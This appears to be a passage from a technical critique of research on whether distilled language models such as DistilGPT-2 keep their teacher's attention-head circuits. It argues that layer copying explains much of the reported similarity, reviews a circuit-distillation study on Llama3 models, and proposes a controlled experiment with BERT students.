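Faumi and Sumanathilaka chose two tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 were already known. In indirect object identification, the model should continue a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". Kevin Wang and collaborators had traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. In the greater-than task, the model should continue a text such as "The siege lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

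| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Indirect object, logit of the right name minus the wrong one | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than, accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-than, probability on valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On the greater-than task, the student assigns valid years 87.7% as much probability as its teacher does. On the name task, it does worse than guessing because it tends to prefer the repeated name. No layer in the student directly raises the correct name's lead by more than 0.02, whereas layer 9 of the teacher raises it by 2.74.

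Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation preserves circuits that fit within the student's depth and destroys those that don't. Their main evidence for preservation is that the attention maps of the student's head L4H1 are very similar to those of L9H1, the teacher's head for comparing years, with a mean correlation of 0.945. They describe this as active remapping of a mechanism from a late layer into a shallower model.

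### Heads inherited by the student

A simpler explanation is that L4H1 started as a copy of L9H1. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021) report in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* that DistilBERT started with copies of BERT's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. Hugging Face's *DistilGPT-2 model checkpoint* page describes DistilGPT-2 as made with the same method. If its developers copied the same layers, the student's layer 4 began as the teacher's layer 9.

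Heads that Haskins and Adams matched by their roles support this explanation:

| Role | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Links each number to earlier ones | L4H4 | L2H4 |
| Carries the numbers to the last position | L7H11 | L3H11 |
| Finds the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 |
| Attends to the previous token | L4H11 | L2H11 |
| Detects repeated items | L1H5 | None found |

The first four heads keep their head number and are exactly where copying would have put them. The fifth comes from layer 1, which wasn't copied, so the student may never have had it. Haskins and Adams suggest instead that the student dropped this head because it mattered little. Neither of the two pairs of heads they matched between BERT and DistilBERT follows the copying rule, so heads can also change roles during training.

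The copying rule also casts doubt on the list of heads that Faumi and Sumanathilaka call available in the student. They counted the circuit's heads in teacher layers 0 to 5 as available and those in layers 6 to 11 as absent, because the student has no layers with those numbers. Counting by copied layers gives a different result:

| Role in the indirect-object circuit | Heads in GPT-2 | In layers 0 to 5 | In copied layers |
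|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detect a repeated token | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Find what followed an earlier occurrence (induction) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Steer attention away from the repeated name | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Copy the right name (name movers) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower the right name's score | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Back up the name movers | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 7 | 15 |

The student therefore probably started with 15 of the circuit's heads, including three of its five name movers. Two of the student heads that Haskins and Adams examined are consistent with this. They found that L5H2, where the copy of the teacher's name mover L11H2 would be, is a weak name mover, and that L3H10, where the copy of the teacher's induction head L7H10 would be, is a weak induction head.

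This weakens the patching results for the indirect-object task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched seven student heads at the positions of the "available" teacher heads and found little effect. But only the two in layer 0 would have started as copies of heads in the circuit. The student's L4H11, for example, would have come from the teacher's L9H11, not the teacher's L4H11. When they searched for name movers, they also chose heads in student layers 0 and 1, although the copies of the teacher's name movers would be in layers 4 and 5.

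The student did fail the task, and the contributions to the right name are near zero in every layer. But the results don't support the explanation that the student lacks the late heads. It may have failed because 11 heads were missing, because the copied heads received unfamiliar inputs, or because training changed them.

One result on the greater-than task is harder to explain by copying. The student's L1H5 had a patching effect of 0.47, close to the 0.56 for the teacher's L1H5, even though the student's layer 1 would have come from the teacher's layer 2. Training may have given this head a new role, but Haskins and Adams found no counterpart to the teacher's L1H5 on their number task.

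Copying may also account for much of the 0.894 similarity. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list proportional pairs that match the copying rule, with student layers 3 and 4 paired with teacher layers 7 and 9. But their formula and one of their tables give teacher layers 6 and 8, so it is unclear which pairs they used for the maps. If they used the listed pairs, the 0.894 measures how closely student heads still resemble the teacher heads they were copied from.

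Comparing DistilGPT-2 with a model that started from the same layers but had no teacher could show what distillation contributed. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues trained such a model on next-word prediction alone. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 44.5, slightly better than DistilGPT-2's 45.3, but DistilGPT-2 was better after fine-tuning (21.1 compared with 22.3). They did not compare attention maps, so the model without a teacher might resemble GPT-2 as closely as DistilGPT-2 does.

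### Similar maps can hide different functions

Even the closely matched heads L9H1 and L4H1 differ. In one of Faumi and Sumanathilaka's examples, the teacher's head puts 0.085 of its attention on the last two digits of the starting year, which the model has to compare, while the student's head puts 0.233 there. A correlation over the whole map gives these digits little weight, and it may also include the zeros for later tokens.

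The two heads also produce different outputs. Haskins and Adams converted each head's contribution at the last position into scores for possible next words. The correct next number was among the top five in 87% of examples for the teacher's head and 97% for the student's. The last number already given was among the top five in 59% of examples for the teacher's head but only 4% for the student's. The student's head is more specialised, which can't be detected by comparing attention maps.

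The student also depends more on individual heads. Silencing L4H1 lowers the student's preference for the right number by 78%, while silencing L9H1 lowers the teacher's by 35%. Silencing the head that carries numbers to the last position lowers the preference by 73% in the student and 42% in the teacher. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the student starts with a smaller preference, 3.75 logits compared with 6.12. Silencing the number-carrying head lowers the preference by almost the same amount in both models, 2.7 logits in the student and 2.5 in the teacher.

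In the indirect-object task, the teacher's L10H6 and the student's L1H6 have similar attention maps, with a correlation of 0.65, but different functions. The teacher's head attends more to the correct name than to the repeated one, while the student's head attends more to the repeated name, by a margin about a fifth as large.

### Training individual heads to match

*Circuit Distillation* offers better evidence about whether a loss can transfer a head's function, because it compares students trained with and without such a loss. The teacher is Llama3-8B, and the student is the 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. Both models read which object is in which box, then name the contents of one box. The added loss compares the outputs of paired teacher and student heads at the last token, not their attention maps.

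The loss uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare two heads. For each head, CKA computes the dot products between that head's outputs for different prompts. It then measures how well the two sets of dot products agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like a value relation, CKA ignores rotations and works with heads of different widths, but it compares prompts instead of tokens.

| Measure on new prompts | Before training | Teacher's answers only | With the head loss |
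|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the right object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of the paired heads' importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is unsurprising because the loss optimizes it directly. The other two measures are more informative. The heads attend more to the right object even though no loss compares attention maps, and path patching shows that heads paired with important teacher heads become more important. Task accuracy also improved, from 73% without the head loss to 77% with it, when training changed only the circuit's heads.

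This is good evidence of partial functional transfer, but the attention measure covers only three pairs of heads, and two heads can be equally important while doing different jobs.

The method also pairs heads oddly. It silences each head and pairs teacher and student heads that leave their models with similar accuracy, rather than those that cause similar drops. With no heads silenced, the teacher scores 85% and the student 68%, so a student head that has no effect on accuracy would pair best with a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy by 17 points. This may be why the importance of paired heads was only weakly correlated before training. The loss seems to have created much of the correspondence instead of strengthening an existing one. The choice of pairs still matters, since random pairing lowered accuracy to 58%.

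### The missing experiment

No equivalent test exists for TinyBERT or the MiniLM methods. MISTILL's trials compared students with and without an attention loss and intervened on their heads, but that loss pooled 40 heads instead of pairing them individually.

A direct test would train several six-layer students of BERT-base on the same text, starting from the same random weights because layers copied from the teacher would make the students resemble it before training began. One student would learn only from the teacher's outputs. Others would also learn from its attention maps, from MiniLM's losses or from MiniLMv2's relations. A control student would get attention targets from the wrong text, to test whether any benefit depends on what the teacher attends to in each sentence. Repeating the experiment with several sets of random starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance.

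This would take modest compute, since Wang and colleagues already trained students with most of these losses on a single processor in their Munich comparison.

The first measurement would compare attention maps on new text. Since a student's heads may not be in the teacher's order, the test should compare every student head with every teacher head and find the best one-to-one pairing. It should then repeat the comparison without the separator token, which receives much of BERT's attention. Searching for the best pairing raises the similarity even between unrelated models, so the test should run the same search on the output-only student and a second BERT trained from different random weights for comparison.

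MiniLMv2's students would be especially interesting to test, because their default loss doesn't require the last layer's attention map to match the teacher's. They might score well on benchmarks even if their attention patterns in that layer differ from the teacher's. The maps may also change during fine-tuning, so the test should measure them before and after.

In the second measurement, researchers would test each head's function by silencing it and recording how much accuracy falls on several kinds of sentences. Suppose silencing a teacher head lowers accuracy by 12 points on sentences that test direct objects and by 1 point on sentences that test pronouns. A student head with drops of 6 points and 0.5 points probably has the same function with half the effect. A student head with drops of 1 point and 12 points is as important overall as the teacher head but has a different function.

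Silencing one head at a time can fail to reveal what a head does if other heads take over its function, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. The test should therefore also silence groups of heads, including the backups. Otherwise, a student that differs from its teacher only in having fewer backup heads could seem to work differently.
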